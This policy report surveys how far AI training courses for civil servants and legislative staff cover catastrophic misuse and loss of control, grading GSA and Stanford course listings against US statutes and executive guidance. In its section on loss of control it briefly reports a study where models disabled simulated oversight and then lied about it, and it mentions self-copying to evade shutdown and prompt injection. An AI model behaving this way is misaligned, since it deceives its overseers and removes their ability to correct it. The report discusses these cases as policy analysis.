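# How much frontier and catastrophic AI risk is taught to policymakers

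## Who trains officials about AI, and which risks a course can cover

Public officials learn what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, how to use them and what can go wrong through courses, briefings and events. Governments provide much of this training, and universities, training firms, companies and advocacy groups provide the rest. The amount of training has grown as government offices have used more AI. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), announced over 70 new e-learning courses for British civil servants in response to departments' increasing use of AI.

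AI courses for officials can cover very different risks, from a chatbot that invents a legal citation in a memo to a more capable system that might one day help a small group make a biological weapon. Learning to catch the invented citation teaches an official nothing about the weapon, so the amount of AI training officials receive is a poor guide to how much they learn about the gravest harms. Finding that out requires looking at what each class covers.

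Civil servants are the largest audience. Most encounter AI as users, buyers or managers of software, and much of their AI training is adoption training, which teaches officials to use, buy or introduce AI tools at work. The British government's collection *Artificial intelligence skills for all* includes a short introduction that began as the 2025 course of One Big Thing, an annual training campaign across the civil service. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, has organised webinars for employees of every agency. GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Training Series for Federal Employees* (2023) had six webinars, and its *2024 AI Community Of Practice Training Series for Government Employees* (2024) had 21.

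Legislative staff are a much smaller group with more direct influence on the law. They draft bills, prepare hearings and advise the members they work for, usually on several subjects at once. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for a three-day event at Stanford University, has biographies of more than twenty participants from both parties and both chambers. Some handle AI full time, while others cover health, energy or appropriations.

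Elected members are the hardest audience to document, because few syllabuses for their training seem to be public. What they learn about AI has to be pieced together from the expert testimony they hear, the task forces they sit on and the advice they take from their staff. One of the Stanford participants, for example, works for Representative Jay Obernolte and helped with the hearings and final report of the Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force that Obernolte chaired.

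Government departments are the main providers of AI training for their own employees. *AI at Work* (2026), from the human resources office of the U.S. Department of Commerce, is a guide for staff to how AI works, what to watch out for and how to use it safely. The department's companion course, *Understanding AI Risks and Mitigations* (2026), covers privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property, trade secrets and the accuracy of chatbot output.

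Universities supply many of the lecturers. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) taught the whole 2023 federal series. In 2024 it taught the technical track, while George Washington University's law school taught procurement and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy taught leadership and policy. AI for Good, a platform of the United Nations' telecommunication agency, also offers public servants a self-paced course that includes Stanford's lectures and material from Apolitical, a network for public servants. The topics Stanford HAI chooses can therefore reach federal employees, congressional staff and officials abroad.

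Outside trainers also teach officials. Graduate School USA's *AI Ethics for Federal Employees* is a live class on spotting and fixing ethical problems in government projects. Companies often contribute by providing speakers. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was listed as a speaker for a dinner at the Stanford boot camp. Advocacy groups also hold courses and briefings, some of them entirely about the most capable AI systems.

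### Frontier AI and its gravest risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. It is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments asked for at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Lawmakers need a firmer boundary, so California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

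Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for weeks. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues does not define the term, but California's Senate Bill 53 does. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) describes the bill as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Future of Privacy Forum also gives a financial threshold of at least $1 billion in damage. A training course does not need exact figures, but these give an idea of the scale.

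Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The public record is most detailed for biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one OpenAI model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report a dispute over what such scores mean, since an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

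Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An example would be a system that copied itself to new servers and kept running there after its developer tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experiments have shown some of the behaviours that such a case could involve. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree sharply about where this leads. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a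 loss of control, but they used evidence from before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover what AI agents did in 2026.

### Six subject categories

No published study appears to have measured how much of officials' AI training, across curricula, covers these risks. A general web search brings up mostly course pages and could easily miss a paper in a journal of education or public administration. Without such a study, the evidence has to come from the course listings, and comparing them requires a common set of categories.

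The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This works well for a scientific survey but badly for our purpose, because it sorts risks by cause, not severity. Online scams and biological weapons both fall under malicious use, and a chatbot's factual errors and loss of control both fall under malfunctions. The six categories below separate the gravest harms from everyday ones.

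| Category | What a session teaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use and productivity | How to use, buy or introduce AI tools | GSA, 2024: "How Does AI Benefit the Federal Government?" |
| Reliability and security of deployed systems | Errors, testing, and protection of AI systems against attack | GSA, 2024: "AI & Security" |
| Bias, privacy and rights | Unfair treatment of groups, use of personal data, legal protections | GSA, 2024: "Generative AI Fairness" |
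| Wider social and economic effects | Jobs, education, health care, energy and the environment | Stanford HAI, 2026: "AI, Automation and the Future of Work" |
| Strategic competition | The contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, for advantage in AI | Stanford HAI, 2026: "AI and National Security: Strategic Competition Lessons for the US" |
| Frontier and catastrophic risk | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and ways to prevent them | An invented case: a class on whether a new model could help a novice to make a pathogen |

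Some subjects could fit more than one category. Cybersecurity is the hardest to place because AI can be the target of an attack or the means of one. A class on protecting an agency's chatbot from hackers belongs under reliability and security, while a class on AI-run attacks that could disable a power grid belongs under frontier and catastrophic risk. Over-reliance is also hard to place. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose their authority, even though no system resists them. A session on that subject goes under wider social and economic effects unless the organisers present it as a danger on a very large scale.

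### Grading a session description

For most sessions, the only public record is the session description, meaning the published title and summary. A session's category depends on its main subject. A separate grade shows whether the description mentions frontier or catastrophic risk at all, so a session mainly about procurement can still get credit for a sentence on biological weapons.

A description counts as explicit if it names catastrophic misuse, loss of control or some other route from AI to harm on a very large scale. It counts as implicit if a lecturer could naturally read it as including such harm, but it would fit a milder lecture equally well. It counts as absent if neither applies. Words such as "safety", "risk" and "frontier" are not enough on their own to make a description explicit or implicit, because their meaning depends on context.

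The 2024 federal series included a one-hour class titled "AI Safety & Robustness". AI researchers often use "safety" to include preventing catastrophe, but GSA's summary of the class lists biased inputs, constantly changing conditions and the difficulty of explaining a system's output. These are problems of making a particular system work properly, so the class falls under reliability and security and is graded "absent" despite its title.

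A class from the 2023 series, "Understanding Foundation Models", is harder to grade. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, so the subject is close to frontier AI. According to its summary, the class would discuss the "expected and unexpected consequences" of these models, along with regulation and best practice. Unexpected consequences might include help with weapons, but they might equally be copyright suits or biased hiring. The speaker, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, later joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and could presumably have discussed severe harm. But the grade has to rest on the published summary, which makes it implicit, though a sceptic could argue for absent. Because of this doubt, any count of classes that teach catastrophic risk should exclude implicit sessions and show them alongside as an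 upper bound.

The 2026 boot camp has a session with "Frontier AI" in its title, about meeting the technology's energy demand. The summary covers the environmental impact of computing, energy storage and transmission, and more efficient research. It doesn't discuss what a frontier model might do or help someone do. The session therefore belongs under wider social and economic effects, and its grade is "absent". A keyword search would have counted both this session and the 2024 class on safety as coverage.

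### Limits of reading syllabuses

Course descriptions are written in advance to promote a class, and the lecture may depart from them. Organisers also reuse their text. The summary for a 2023 federal class on safe and robust AI, which mentions driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, appears almost word for word in the Stanford HAI programme for August 2026, under different speakers. Another sign of reuse is that the programme dates its first day of session descriptions Monday, August 11, which was a Monday in 2025 and a Tuesday in 2026. The repeated text shows how the organisers chose to describe the subject, but it isn't good evidence that the lecturers had nothing new to say after three years in which the technology changed so much.

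The boot camp also sets aside time for questions on its second and third mornings. One participant, policy counsel to a senator, mentions a special interest in AI alignment and control in his biography. If he asked about it, the whole group may have heard an answer that appears in no agenda. A summary may also list biological weapons when the lecturer spends only two minutes on them. A few courses have fuller records. The U.S. Department of Commerce publishes transcripts of its staff training, so readers can check what was taught, but a transcript of a scripted online course is far easier to publish than one of a live seminar.

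Public listings don't include classified briefings, and this gap probably matters more for catastrophic misuse than for any other subject. Bengio and colleagues note that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns states' use of AI, and that evaluators sometimes withhold results because they are too sensitive. Officials with security clearances may therefore hear a good deal about weapons that doesn't appear in public listings, so the listings are a better guide to what ordinary civil servants are offered than to what defence officials know.

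Finally, two programmes with the same share of explicit sessions could differ greatly in how much they taught and to whom. The boot camp's class on national security is scheduled for ninety minutes, and most of the others for an hour. A federal webinar is open to every government employee, while an hour-long class at Stanford reaches a few dozen people at most, several of whom write AI legislation. Listings also don't show how many people enrolled, stayed to the end or remembered any of the material.

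## What laws and official frameworks require courses to teach about risk

A US federal statute requires the government to offer AI training to part of its workforce and lists the topics it must include. Since 2023, two presidents and their staff have added further instructions. These texts set a minimum, which a training office can meet in a single hour or go well beyond. They are therefore good evidence of what an agency must offer, but weak evidence of what its employees learn.

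None of the federal training provisions discussed below requires or forbids a course to mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

### The AI Training Act of 2022

President Biden signed the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (AI Training Act) in October 2022. It made the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, responsible for a training programme, in coordination with the head of the General Services Administration (GSA). The director had a year to set it up and must provide it at least annually after that.

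The Act covers a narrower audience than its short title suggests. It applies to employees of executive agencies who work in programme management, research and testing, procurement, logistics or cost estimating, and agency heads can add other staff. It does not cover members of Congress, their aides, the Department of Defense or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Those last two bodies probably have the most reason to think about mass-casualty weapons, and their exclusion may help explain why the topic list has nothing on the subject. The Act requires the director to provide the programme but does not require any employee to attend it.

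Congress intended the programme to ensure that these employees have "knowledge of the capabilities and risks associated with AI", a phrase that could cover any risk. The six required topics are more specific, and the table below sorts them by the categories and grades set out earlier.

| Required topic in the 2022 Act | Nearest category | Frontier or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The science underlying AI and how it works | General background | Absent |
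| Introductory concepts about the technology's features | General background | Absent |
| How AI can benefit the federal government | Use and productivity | Absent |
| The risks posed by AI, "including discrimination and risks to privacy" | Bias, privacy and rights | Absent |
| Ways to mitigate those risks, including work on reliable, safe and trustworthy AI | Reliability and security of deployed systems | Absent |
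| Future trends, "including trends for homeland and national security and innovation" | Strategic competition, or frontier and catastrophic risk, depending on the lecture | Implicit |

The fourth topic gets the grade "absent" because its only examples are discrimination and privacy. However, the word "including" in a statute normally introduces examples rather than a complete list, so a lecture entirely about engineered pathogens would still fall under "the risks posed by AI".

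Someone could argue that the Act requires a lecture on the largest risks, because the words before "including" have no limit and a course that skipped those risks would give an incomplete account. But the Act asks only for "information relating to" each topic. Twenty minutes on biased hiring software and leaked personal data is information relating to the risks posed by AI, so an agency lawyer could approve a course that never mentions loss of control. Congress also set no minimum time and no test of what participants know, and it told the director to measure only participation and feedback.

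The examples probably matter more in practice than in law, because someone who designs a course from a statutory checklist will tend to start with the risks it lists, in this case discrimination and privacy.

National security appears only under future trends. A lecture on it could be about China's chip industry, border surveillance or a chatbot that helps someone build a bomb. The fifth topic, on mitigation, refers only to the risks in the fourth. A course therefore has to explain how agencies can reduce discrimination, but it doesn't have to explain what anyone might do about a national security trend.

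The list is also old by the standards of the field, as the Senate passed the text in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To keep the programme current, the Act requires updates at least every two years that add "new information relating to AI" and still cover the six topics. Counting from the October 2023 deadline for the first programme, the first update was due by October 2025, and three more will be due before the Act expires.

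The update duty lets the director add catastrophic risk without asking Congress. Developers' 2025 test results on biological weapons are plainly new information relating to AI, but so is the release of a better tool for summarising meetings, and the Act gives no guidance on which should get course time.

The statute expires in October 2032, ten years after its enactment. Agencies could continue the training voluntarily after that, but the law would no longer require it. Until the statute expires, a list of topics from 2021 remains the legal minimum unless Congress amends it, and how current the course stays depends on the officials who revise it.

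### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

A year after the Act, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order explicitly describes catastrophic risk, but not in the parts about training. The clearest passage is its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target; and evading human control through deception.

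The order's training provisions were much milder. Under one of its general principles, federal workers were to receive enough training to understand the "benefits, risks, and limitations of AI for their job functions". Tying the training to job functions narrows it considerably, since few federal jobs involve pathogens or AI that escapes human control. A later section required every agency head to start or expand AI training for employees, managers and leaders, including those in policy, procurement and law. The training was meant to help them find uses for AI in public services and mitigate its risks. The section also called for agencies to let non-technical staff use training funds for AI courses, which may have mattered more to policy advisers than anything in the order about course content.

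The order connected training to severe harm in one indirect way. It directed OMB to include recommendations on AI training in its guidance to agencies, "in accordance with the principles set out in this order". The first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, and it mentions dangers involving biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A training office could have scheduled a class on AI and biological weapons on that basis, but it could also have read only the words "job functions" and scheduled one on privacy. The provision counts as implicit, and of these federal instruments it comes closest to requiring a course to cover catastrophic risk.

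President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, published at the end of that month (Federal Register, 2025), required senior officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. According to the trade publication Government Technology, experts had expected the new administration to do less about discrimination and more about the workforce and cybersecurity.

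The AI Training Act stayed in force because an executive order can't repeal a statute. The revocation ended the wider duty to train managers and policy staff, and the link to biotechnology. Those provisions could have led courses to cover catastrophic risk, but they didn't require it.

### OMB's 2025 memorandum

OMB filled part of the gap in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its workforce section opens with a different reason for training from the 2022 Act's: "Training the Federal workforce about AI improves efficiency and increases AI adoption." Under the memorandum, employees need at least to know "how to use AI responsibly in performing their official duties". The section does not contain the word "risk" and, apart from "responsibly", has nothing on what could go wrong.

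The section is also weakly binding. Agencies "should" use training programmes such as the annual one that OMB and GSA provide (a footnote cites the 2022 Act), and "should" develop more hands-on technical training where they need it. OMB used "must" for other requirements, such as appointing a chief AI officer. Large agencies must also publish an AI strategy that includes a plan to achieve "AI literacy" among non-specialists who work with the technology. A strategy could define literacy to include understanding frontier risk, though nothing in the memorandum suggests this.

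OMB wrote at length about risk outside the workforce section. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and stop using it if they can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, as might happen in a system that screens benefit claims. The risks OMB describes, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concern the efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness or lawfulness of a decision or action resulting from AI use. Most of these fall under what this report calls reliability, bias and rights.

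The memorandum governs only the AI that agencies use themselves. It excludes national security systems and the regulation of how anyone else uses AI. A document about office software and benefit systems would not normally cover biological weapons, so it would be unfair to conclude that OMB considers catastrophic risk unimportant. But officials who write rules for AI companies do a different job from those who use chatbots, and OMB wrote its training guidance almost entirely for chatbot users.

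### The AI Action Plan

Three months later the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set out the administration's wider policy. Its main proposal on training for federal staff is that all employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models should "have access to, and appropriate training for, such tools". This training is meant to help staff adopt AI, and "frontier" here describes a product they should be using. The proposal is one of the plan's "recommended policy actions", so agencies would be obliged to follow it only after a further instruction, such as a new OMB memorandum.

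Other parts of the plan address severe harm. The introduction calls for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks", and other sections cover biosecurity and the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the Commerce Department would keep working with frontier developers to understand how their systems might spread chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Another law firm, Steptoe, wrote in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that these ideas would be familiar to people who work on AI safety, even though the administration avoided that phrase. Steptoe added that most of the measures were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations.

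The plan also acknowledges that AI is hard to control. According to the White House, technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also proposes something close to training, in the form of meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers would share what they have learned about evaluating AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, would host them.

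Under the plan, specialists who test models learn about severe risk, while most employees get help with the tools. There's a reasonable case for this, since a payroll clerk doesn't need to know how a laboratory measures a model's skill in virology, and learning it would take time from protecting personal data. But the plan leaves out generalist officials and political appointees, who have to decide what to do when the specialists report a worrying result and may learn the subject from a briefing paper the night before.

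The White House plan recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. It does not ask NIST to remove catastrophic risk. If trainers follow the revised guide, their courses will cover less about bias and wider social effects.

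### Bills to amend the 2022 Act

In June 2025, Representatives Nancy Mace and Shontel Brown introduced the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*. It was a second attempt to expand the 2022 law, according to FedScoop's *Nancy Mace reintroduces federal AI training bill* (2025). The bill would extend the training to supervisors, management officials and staff in data and technology jobs, and would move the programme from OMB to GSA. It would keep the 2022 law's ten-year expiry, despite the word "Extension" in its title.

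The bill would add a third example to the topic on risks, "the risks posed to the Federal Government". A lecturer might take that to mean leaks of official data or an AI-run cyberattack on a ministry's systems. But the bill would also replace the topic on future trends, which contains the list's only mention of national security, with one on what agencies should consider when they develop, deploy and manage AI. More managers would have access to training, but the statutory list would give them less reason to expect it to cover weapons.

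The bill would also give the programme a second purpose, which is to teach the requirements and best practices that GSA sets in line with OMB's guidance on government AI, such as M-25-21. The topic list currently stays the same when the presidency changes hands. Under the bill, part of the course would change whenever OMB rewrote its memorandum, so a future administration could quickly add catastrophic risk and its successor could remove it just as quickly.

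Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August 2026, still listed Mace's bill as introduced, fourteen months after she filed it. The tracker gave the same status to the AI Training for National Security Act, which would require training on AI cybersecurity for military personnel and the Defense Department's civilian employees. That bill would cover some of the people whom the 2022 Act leaves out, but the training could be about protecting military systems, AI-run attacks or both.

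The tracker is selective, and a larger bill could also include a new training requirement. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 enacted laws with AI provisions by May 2025, nearly half of them spending or defence legislation. In July 2026, the House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which covers AI among other subjects.

One bill on severe harm, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, has moved further and passed the House in November 2025, according to Steptoe. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorists might use generative AI against the United States. The bill would produce a report for officials but no course, and specialists would do the work, as in the Action Plan.

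### Summits, speeches and binding text

Political language about AI changed far more between 2023 and 2025 than the law on training did. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, countries including the United States and China agreed to a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that onerous regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology, and the White House quoted him in the introduction to the Action Plan. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In June the Commerce Department turned the American safety institute into CAISI.

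The Congressional Research Service cautiously described the American change as a move from AI safety towards security concerns. That need not mean less attention to severe harm, since security includes threats such as biological weapons. Loss of control fits less easily under security because it may not involve an enemy, but it remains part of policy through the Action Plan's research programme on AI control.

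Training requirements in the binding texts changed less. The 2022 Act's six topics appear to have stayed the same. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended a broad duty to train managers and policy staff, and OMB's memorandum gave efficiency and adoption as the reasons for training. Neither removed a requirement to teach catastrophic risk, because none had ever existed, even in the month of the Bletchley summit. After July 2025, a training office that wanted to run a class on AI and biological weapons could cite the Act's topic on risks and the Action Plan's section on biosecurity, but it could also omit the subject and still comply with the Act, as before.

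## What course listings for civil servants show

GSA publishes a title and summary for each class in its training series for government employees. None of the 27 summaries from 2023 and 2024 mentions catastrophic misuse, loss of control or any other way AI could cause very large-scale harm. Three are vague enough that the lecturer could have covered such harm. The other 24 are about how AI works, how to buy and use it, and how to keep it fair, private and reliable.

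### The 2023 and 2024 series, class by class

In 2023 GSA offered six one-hour webinars, all taught by Stanford HAI. In 2024 it offered 21 one-hour webinars: seven on acquisition, eight on technical subjects, and six on leadership and policy. The table below sorts the classes by main subject, with an extra row for those that mostly explain the technology.

| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
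| General background | **3:** Navigating the AI Landscape; Understanding Foundation Models; The Future of AI Innovation | **6:** Navigating the AI Landscape; Building and Training Foundation Models; Training Cost-Effective Large Language Models; Multimodal Foundation Models; AI Foundations for Decision Makers; Future Trends in AI |
| Use and productivity | **1:** Modernizing a Mammoth | **6:** Buying AI; How Does AI Benefit the Federal Government?; Developing a Long-Term AI Acquisition Strategy; National Security AI Acquisitions; Compliance with AI-Related Regulations; AI Strategies and Insights |
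| Reliability and security of deployed systems | **1:** Mitigating Risk | **4:** AI Safety & Robustness; HELM and Benchmarking Foundation Models; AI Auditing; AI & Security |
| Bias, privacy and rights | **1:** Addressing Bias and Data Privacy Concerns | **5:** Risk Management & Ethics; Data Privacy Considerations; Privacy & Security; Generative AI Fairness; Risk & Mitigation |
| Wider social and economic effects | **0** | **0** |
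| Strategic competition | **0** | **0** |
| Frontier and catastrophic risk | **0** | **0** |
| Total | **6** | **21** |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Risk Management & Ethics" covers ethical questions in buying AI, so it could go under use and productivity. The class on HELM, Stanford's system for comparing language models, could go under general background. Moving them would change the counts in the upper rows but leave the bottom row at zero.

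None of the 27 classes is mainly about jobs, energy or competition with China either. GSA left out most of what AI might do outside an agency's own offices, not only catastrophic risk.

The next table counts the grades, which take in the whole summary and not only the main subject.

| Frontier or catastrophic risk | 2023 | 2024 acquisition | 2024 technical | 2024 leadership and policy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
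| Explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Absent | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

The implicit class from 2023 is "Understanding Foundation Models", whose listing mentions "unexpected consequences". In 2024 the broadest statement about harm was in the summary of a class on long-term purchasing strategy. The summary lists "how AI could harm the federal government and U.S. citizens" between a point about explaining a system's output and one about complying with statutes. A lecturer could have talked about engineered pathogens then, but a faulty or biased product seems a likelier example in an hour on procurement.

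"Future Trends in AI" is also implicit. Its summary mentions emerging trends and how to "anticipate and prepare for future developments in the field", which could refer to models that help novices build weapons or to cheaper chatbots. The AI Training Act's version of this topic refers to homeland and national security, but GSA's summary does not.

"AI & Security" was about how AI systems can be attacked and protected, not about attacks that use AI. "National Security AI Acquisitions" covers the special requirements for buying AI for national security agencies. "Navigating the AI Landscape" includes "narrow vs. general AI", and many arguments about loss of control start from the idea of a general AI, but the listing includes the phrase among basic concepts, next to a mathematical method for training neural networks. All three are graded absent.

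The HELM class is harder to grade. Developers use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to check whether a model has dangerous skills. But in its summary, GSA mentions only the general value of understanding what systems can do and of making developers more transparent. Grading the class as implicit would raise the upper bound from three classes to four.

The leadership track closely follows the AI Training Act's list of topics. Separate classes cover the science of AI and its technological features, its uses in government, and future trends. "Risk & Mitigation" lists "bias and privacy concerns" as examples of risk, similar to the Act's examples of discrimination and privacy. "AI & Security" repeats the Act's wording about "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" AI. GSA advertised the series as fulfilling the Act, so it probably started from the Act's list and kept the examples.

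The change of president in 2025 can't explain what is missing from these summaries. GSA ran the 2024 series in September and October, less than a year after the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic harm. President Biden's executive order was still in force, and GSA advertised the series as meeting the order's training requirements.

The lecturers may have covered more than the summaries mention. Mykel Kochenderfer, whom Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* describes as an expert in AI safety, has long taught in the GSA programme and could easily have answered a question about loss of control. But an official choosing classes from the list would have had no reason to expect the subject to come up.

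### How many people registered

GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) counted over 12,000 registrants while the series was still running, 41% more than the year before. After the last class, GSA updated the figure to more than 14,000, from nearly 200 government organisations, and reported an average satisfaction rating of 92%.

Stanford HAI counted far fewer. It reported a record of more than 3,500 government employees in its part of the 2024 series, and more than 10,000 registrations over three years. GSA's 41% increase implies about 8,500 registrants in 2023, when Stanford taught every class. Stanford's 2024 figure would not be a record by that count, so the two organisations must have counted differently. GSA may have counted people once for each class they signed up for, though neither organisation explains its method.

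So between 3,500 and 14,000 different people probably registered in 2024. Even the higher figure is a small part of a federal civilian workforce of more than two million, and some registrants worked for state or local governments. The summaries are good evidence of what GSA chose to offer, but most federal employees never signed up for these classes.

### What GSA offered in 2025 and 2026

GSA planned to reuse the 2024 lectures in 2025. It rebroadcast the recordings and arranged for agencies to load them into their own learning systems from early 2025. GSA does not appear to have advertised a new live series that year, so employees who took the training then probably watched lectures from autumn 2024.

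The AI Training Act required an update by October 2025, and GSA may have revised the modules to meet that deadline. Past training and recordings are on a members' site that requires a government sign-in, according to GSA's *Events and training* (2026), so the public can't compare the versions.

GSA's strategy for its own staff shows more clearly what it wanted from training in 2025. GSA (2025) made "drudge reduction", the automation of repetitive tasks, its first priority for AI. It invested in learning sessions and "Friday Demo Days", where employees show colleagues their AI projects to encourage them to adopt the tools. In GSA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Learning Path*, "safety" is part of approving office software. Employees must register any new use of AI, such as trying out a public tool with public information, with an "AI Safety Team".

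GSA's largest public event in the first half of 2026 seems to have been "Accelerating gen AI adoption: Strategies for success", a four-hour online symposium on 3 June. GSA (2026) scheduled eight breakout sessions, including ones on writing prompts, preparing data, the law of AI procurement and two ways for agencies to get AI tools. Another was "Generative AI Agent Security 101". An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as searching files and then sending an email. The session could cover agents that act against instructions, but a beginners' class is more likely to cover protecting agents from hackers.

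The agenda gives session titles but no summaries, so grading it takes more guesswork. None of the titles counts as explicit. The closing speech, "The Future of AI", by GSA's chief information officer, counts as implicit for the same reason as "Future Trends in AI". GSA opened the event to federal, state and local employees, contractors, military personnel and academics, and mentioned responsible deployment, security and privacy among its topics (GSA, 2026).

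The nine-week course that began in July 2026, GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, is more demanding. Its listing describes a weekly one-hour class with assigned textbook chapters and a quiz before each session. Participants need some software engineering knowledge and should already understand how large language models work. Topics include architecture, memory, deployment, reliability, and safety. The nine classes cover only the first of the course's three sections.

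GSA's course page does not explain what "safety" covers. The details are in a separate study plan on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents. Based on the course page, the grade is implicit, because a course that teaches engineers to build systems that act by themselves could naturally cover how such a system might escape control, but could equally cover only crashes, bad data and wrong answers. The grade would change to explicit if the study plan had a chapter on agents that resist shutdown.

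The course page also has a notice that the programme "does not include ethics content". The notice is part of a statement about professional education credits for accountants, whose state boards require separate ethics training, so it is not evidence that the course leaves out moral questions or ignores harm.

Graduate School USA also has a course for officials on AI agents, with a fuller outline. Its first module covers three degrees of human oversight, the "containment boundary" around an agent, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to hijack the AI that reads it. These practical lessons in keeping AI under human direction come closer to loss of control than anything in GSA's 2024 summaries. However, they deal with a single agent doing one workflow in a government office. A student would learn when a person should approve an agent's action, but might not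 hear that some researchers worry about AI systems that nobody could stop.

Other agencies' courses are similar. OSMRE, the Interior Department's office for regulating surface coal mining, has listed a course called "Benefits and Risks of AI". Its description says employees will learn to improve productivity "while understanding and mitigating associated risks", but gives no example of a risk.

### "Super Intelligence"

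By autumn 2026, GSA's training pages had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The AI Community of Practice, the network of government employees that runs the training, had become the SI Community of Practice. In technical use, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and many arguments about loss of control involve it. Readers of the new pages might therefore think GSA had begun teaching civil servants about such AI.

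The new name came from an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order requires executive agencies to use the new term in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary tools such as chatbots that summarise emails. Agencies don't have to revise old regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

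Trump had argued for the change a week earlier at the United Nations. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes his reason: "The use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake." The order refers to the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). These are reasons for optimism about AI and have nothing to do with warning officials about it.

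Critics say the term "superintelligence" is misleading. Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said that it exaggerates what AI can currently do, according to The Week. Tom's Hardware pointed out that scientists already use the word for something else, and that Anthropic had listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its investor prospectus. Officials who come across both uses will have to work out from context whether the word refers to a benefits chatbot or to AI that ends human control.

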